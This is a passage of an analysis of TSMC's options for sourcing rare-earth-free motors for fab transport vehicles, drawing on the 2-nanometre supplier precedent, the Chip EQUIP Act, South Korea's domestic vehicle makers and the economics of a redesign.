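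TSMC might reduce this problem by sharing spares between fabs, since its *Intelligent Operations* describes a transport system that serves and connects several of its large fabs. It would first need a list of its motors. In the survey Buchert describes, industrial users usually knew little about the technical details of their motors. Asking suppliers about magnets would help TSMC even if it ended up storing motors instead of changing them.

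### The 2-nanometre precedent

TSMC has reportedly excluded suppliers over their nationality before. In August 2025 Nikkei Asia reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company would use no Chinese-made equipment in its new 2-nanometre lines, which make its most advanced chips. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eliminates Chinese Equipment Use in 2nm Production* (2025), TSMC's earlier lines had included etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC and equipment from Mattson Technology, an American company that a Chinese investor bought in 2016.

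About a year earlier, TSMC had looked into removing Chinese tools from its 3-nanometre lines, which had been in mass production since 2022. Taiwan News, citing Nikkei, reported that replacing a qualified supplier there was slow and risky. Even changing non-critical parts can reduce quality and yield, the share of chips that work, according to The Decoder's *TSMC is removing all Chinese equipment from its 2 nm chip factories*. So TSMC waited for a new generation of production lines. If it treats motors the same way, rare-earth-free vehicles will appear first in new fabs.

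The motive was different, though. TSMC wanted to avoid trouble with the Chip EQUIP Act, a proposed American law that would stop companies that receive US subsidies from buying Chinese tools. The law would not require TSMC to change its magnets, because the House version, US Congress' *Chip EQUIP Act* (2025), covers complete machines from "foreign entities of concern", including automated material-handling systems, but expressly excludes parts and subcomponents. As introduced, the bill would have banned a wafer vehicle from a listed Chinese company but allowed a Japanese vehicle with Chinese magnets. A House subcommittee amended the bill and sent it to the full committee on 1 September 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip EQUIP Act*, and it was not yet law.

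TSMC also had other tools to choose from. It qualified only Japanese, American and European equipment for the 2-nanometre lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly cuts Chinese chipmaking tools from 2nm fabs*. A buyer can replace AMEC with an established competitor, but a supplier may first have to develop a rare-earth-free motor for fab vehicles. The precedent is good evidence that TSMC will change suppliers for political reasons, but weak evidence that it can get a new product quickly.

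South Korea offers a closer comparison because it replaced the vehicles themselves. Its chipmakers relied heavily on Japan's Daifuku until domestic companies such as SEMES and SFA developed alternatives. Japanese export restrictions in 2019 sped up the change, according to Kim, but Samsung had already installed SEMES vehicles at Pyeongtaek in 2016, The Elec reports. Digital Today reported that SEMES had shipped 10,000 vehicles by 2024. Samsung owns SEMES, which probably made it easier to agree on who would pay for development and to guarantee orders. TSMC would have to negotiate both with an outside supplier.

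### Who would pay for a redesign

Newtalk's account of TSMC's request gives no sign that the company has offered to pay for new motors.

TSMC has some power to make suppliers absorb the cost. Tom's Hardware, citing Digitimes, reported that TSMC was auditing Taiwanese equipment and materials companies in 2025, and that those with gross margins well above TSMC's own 58% or heavy sales to China risked losing their approved-supplier status. But the leading vehicle makers are Japanese, and Daifuku, whose orders are rising strongly, can probably refuse an unprofitable request more easily than a small Taiwanese company that depends on TSMC.

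The redesign cost per vehicle depends mostly on how many vehicles the supplier sells. Suppose a new motor costs $10 million to design and qualify (an invented figure). Spread over one fab's 1,850 vehicles, that adds about $5,400 to each, or 19% of the price Kim reports. Over 10,000 vehicles, it adds $1,000 to each, or 3.5%. The same $10 million would buy five-year stocks for between seven and eight large fabs, so a redesign looks more reasonable for a company with many fabs, such as TSMC, than for a company with one.

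A supplier would therefore want to sell the motor to other chipmakers. Daifuku also supplies Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, according to The Elec. Those customers face the same Chinese licensing rules, but they might not pay more for a heavier motor while the current one is still available. They would also have to qualify it themselves. Vehicle makers use proprietary designs that can require custom adjustments and extra checks, Digital Today reports, so approval at one fab would not automatically apply at another.

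The demand could also disappear. Rare-earth prices rose sharply in 2010 and 2011, but Buchert concluded that the high prices were too brief to bring lasting change. A supplier that remembers this may hesitate to spend $10 million on a motor whose appeal depends on how Beijing treats export licences. TSMC could reduce that risk by paying part of the development cost or committing to buy a certain number of vehicles. If it did, it would probably gain more by letting the supplier sell the motor to everyone than by asking for exclusive use, because the price would fall and other fabs would help find faults.
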